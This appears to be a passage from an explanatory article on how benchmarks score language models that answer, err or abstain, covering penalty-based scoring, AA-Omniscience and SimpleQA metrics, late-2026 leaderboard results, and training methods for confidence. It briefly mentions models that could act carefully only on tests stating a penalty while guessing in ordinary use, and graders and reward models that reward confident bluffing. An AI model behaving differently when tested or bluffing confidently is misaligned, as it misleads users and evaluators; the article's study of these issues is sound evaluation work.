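With $t = .75$, answering only above the threshold in the ten-prediction example earns 5 − 3 = 2 points. Answering everything earns 7 − 9 = −2, and declining everything earns 0. This scoring is Chow's rule in another form, with an abstention cost of $c = 1-t$. The score equals the number of questions minus $1/c$ times the total cost, so the costs of 2 and 3 found earlier at $c = .25$ give 10 − 8 = 2 and 10 − 12 = −2.

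Penalties of this kind are old, and several school examinations have used them. Kalai and colleagues add what they call an open rubric, in which each question states its penalty, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given. In their two-sample experiment, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so it would have counted against them on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

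| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with two-sample check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .43 | .46 | .55 |
| GPT-5 | .05 | .18 | .30 |
| Grok 4 | .02 | .22 | .26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .07 | .14 | .17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models even without the check, so they could adjust to the stakes to some extent, but not enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero and would have done better by declining everything.

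Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could therefore learn to be careful on tests that state a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation. A test that doesn't state the penalty is closer to ordinary use, but its designer has to choose a penalty that suits the user's situation.

### How current tests score the three outcomes

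SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, and AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in 2025, count wrong answers separately from refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong answers and $N$ the number of questions. The last column gives the value for the ten-prediction example.

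| Score | Formula | In terms of the four cells | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (both tests) | $C/N$ | $TC/N$ | .50 |
| SimpleQA, correct given attempted | $C/(C+W)$ | 1 − selective risk | .83 |
| SimpleQA, F-score | $2C/(N+C+W)$ | no equivalent | .63 |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | $100\,(C-W)/N$ | $100\,(\text{UAcc} + a - 1)$ | 40 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | $W/(N-C)$ | $FC/(FC+TU+FU)$ | .20 |

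Here $a$ is the accuracy the model would have if it answered everything, which is .7 in the example. The net score has a penalty of 1, so a refusal counts as half an error, as UAcc also implies. The net score suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) uses the same score.

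The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. Answering one more question, with probability $p$ of being right, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $p$ is above half the current F-score. In the SimpleQA experiment, the F-score works out to .23 for GPT-5-mini and .21 for o4-mini. The more careful model ranks first, but GPT-5-mini could still raise its expected score by guessing whenever it had more than a 12% chance of being right.

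The hallucination rate resembles 1 − USen, the share of errors that the model failed to flag, but its denominator also includes flagged correct answers. In the example, the hallucination rate is .20 and 1 − USen is .33. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered correctly.

### Results in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which dropped the questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A model's three outcomes can be calculated from its net score and either its hallucination rate, which was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, or its accuracy, which was 68% for Claude Fable 5.1. The shares below are accurate to about one percentage point, and "declined" includes partial answers.

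| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk | Score at L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but made nearly five times as many errors. It is better only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer. This comparison assumes that neither model would behave differently if the question included a higher penalty, but the open-rubric experiment suggests that both might.

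Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%) but was not among the top three by net score. Its accuracy must therefore have been at most about 49%, which is about ten points below Carbon's.

Scores on the original version of the test rose quickly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored 0 and beaten most of them. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the same version with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

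Earlier rankings also had different leaders for accuracy and caution. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model (57%) and Grok 4.20 as the one with the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It probably declined nearly everything, since a model of that size stores few obscure facts. Reading the hallucination rate next to accuracy shows when a model has a low rate because it rarely answers.

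### Abstaining on scientific claims

Scientific claims need a distinction between "the evidence is insufficient", which can be a correct verdict, and "I can't judge the evidence", which is an abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* keeps the two apart. Its system works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks a claim into conditions that must hold and marks the critical ones.
2. A second, smaller model estimates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition.
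3. A fixed rule gives the verdict. For claims, one contradicted critical condition means "refuted", support for all of them means "supported", and anything else means "not enough information".
4. The system abstains if its confidence is below a threshold.

The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the critical conditions, which is a questionable choice. If the evidence strongly supports one condition (a gap of .95) and doesn't address another (.01), the verdict is "not enough information" with a confidence of .95, which comes entirely from the condition that isn't in doubt. If the evidence doesn't address any of the conditions, the same verdict is better founded, but its confidence is close to zero and the system abstains.

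The paper tested six language models on one collection of scientific claims and one of biomedical questions. Accuracy on these tasks varied only modestly between the models. Abstaining on low-confidence cases made more difference, substantially reducing the error rate at moderate coverage.

The paper's cost scheme penalizes endorsing a false claim more than rejecting a true one, and gives abstention a cost of zero. Taken literally, the best strategy under this scheme is never to answer. The system avoids that outcome only because the paper also requires a minimum coverage.

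### Training models to know when to answer

Tran, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Answer*, studied models that answer questions about videos with sound. The best model was right more than 77% of the time, but when limited to a 1% error rate, it could answer only about 14% of the questions. The 14% is slightly too high because it uses the threshold that worked best on the test data.

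Tran and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained two small additions. One predicts from the model's internal features whether the answer is right, and the other sets the weight of that prediction relative to the highest class probability. The combined score improved the risk-coverage trade-off for three models on three datasets.

Luo and colleagues change the language model itself through reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer the model produces and makes it more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence has no effect on it. An existing alternative subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, which encourages calibration. Luo and colleagues instead rank all the answers in a batch by stated confidence and reward each answer by its weight in AURC, positive if the answer is right and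 negative if it is wrong. Four of the ten predictions illustrate the difference.

| Answer | Usual reward | Calibration reward | AURC-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, .99 | 1 | 1.00 | +2.93 |
| Wrong, .95 | 0 | −.90 | −1.43 |
| Right, .55 | 1 | .80 | +.21 |
| Wrong, .51 | 0 | −.26 | −.10 |

AURC only penalises errors. Luo and colleagues added the positive rewards because a model would otherwise learn nothing from its correct answers. This doesn't change which ranking is best for a fixed set of answers.

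For a single answer, the reward shares the weakness of Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy. An answer has the highest expected reward at the top of the ranking if it is more likely right than wrong, and at the bottom if it is more likely wrong. Training could therefore push confidence towards the two ends of the scale. The batch limits this effect, because the weights add up to a fixed total and the answers can't all be at the top. In practice, the method gave a substantially better risk-coverage trade-off than either of the other rewards, both on the kinds of task used in training and on new ones.

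Many models also learn from a reward model, a separate network that imitates human ratings of replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a wrong answer higher when it expresses doubt. In 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, the version with doubt scored higher less than half the time. For one reward model on MMLU, it scored higher in only 2.4% of cases. On a set of mathematics questions, four reward models usually scored a confident wrong answer above a correct answer that expressed doubt. Training on such scores would teach a model to express less doubt when it is uncertain. A correction inside the reward models removed most of the bias, raising the 2.4% to 47.1%.

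### When the marking is wrong

Marking errors affect scores more when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a grader marks a right answer as wrong, the model loses the point for the answer and also incurs the penalty $L$, so its score drops by $1 + L$. That is 4 points at a target of .75 and 10 at .9. At the .9 target, marking right answers as wrong on 1% of the questions would lower the score by 10 points per 100 questions, enough to reorder a leaderboard.

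Language models do much of this grading because correct answers can take many forms. Kalai and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to grade SimpleQA answers, warn that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards bluffing.

Human graders also make systematic mistakes. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked, yet both had been counting requests for clarification as errors. An audit reclassified 247 replies as refusals, 238 of them to questions with a missing detail. If all 238 had counted as wrong answers, selective risk on those questions would have been 68% instead of 52%.
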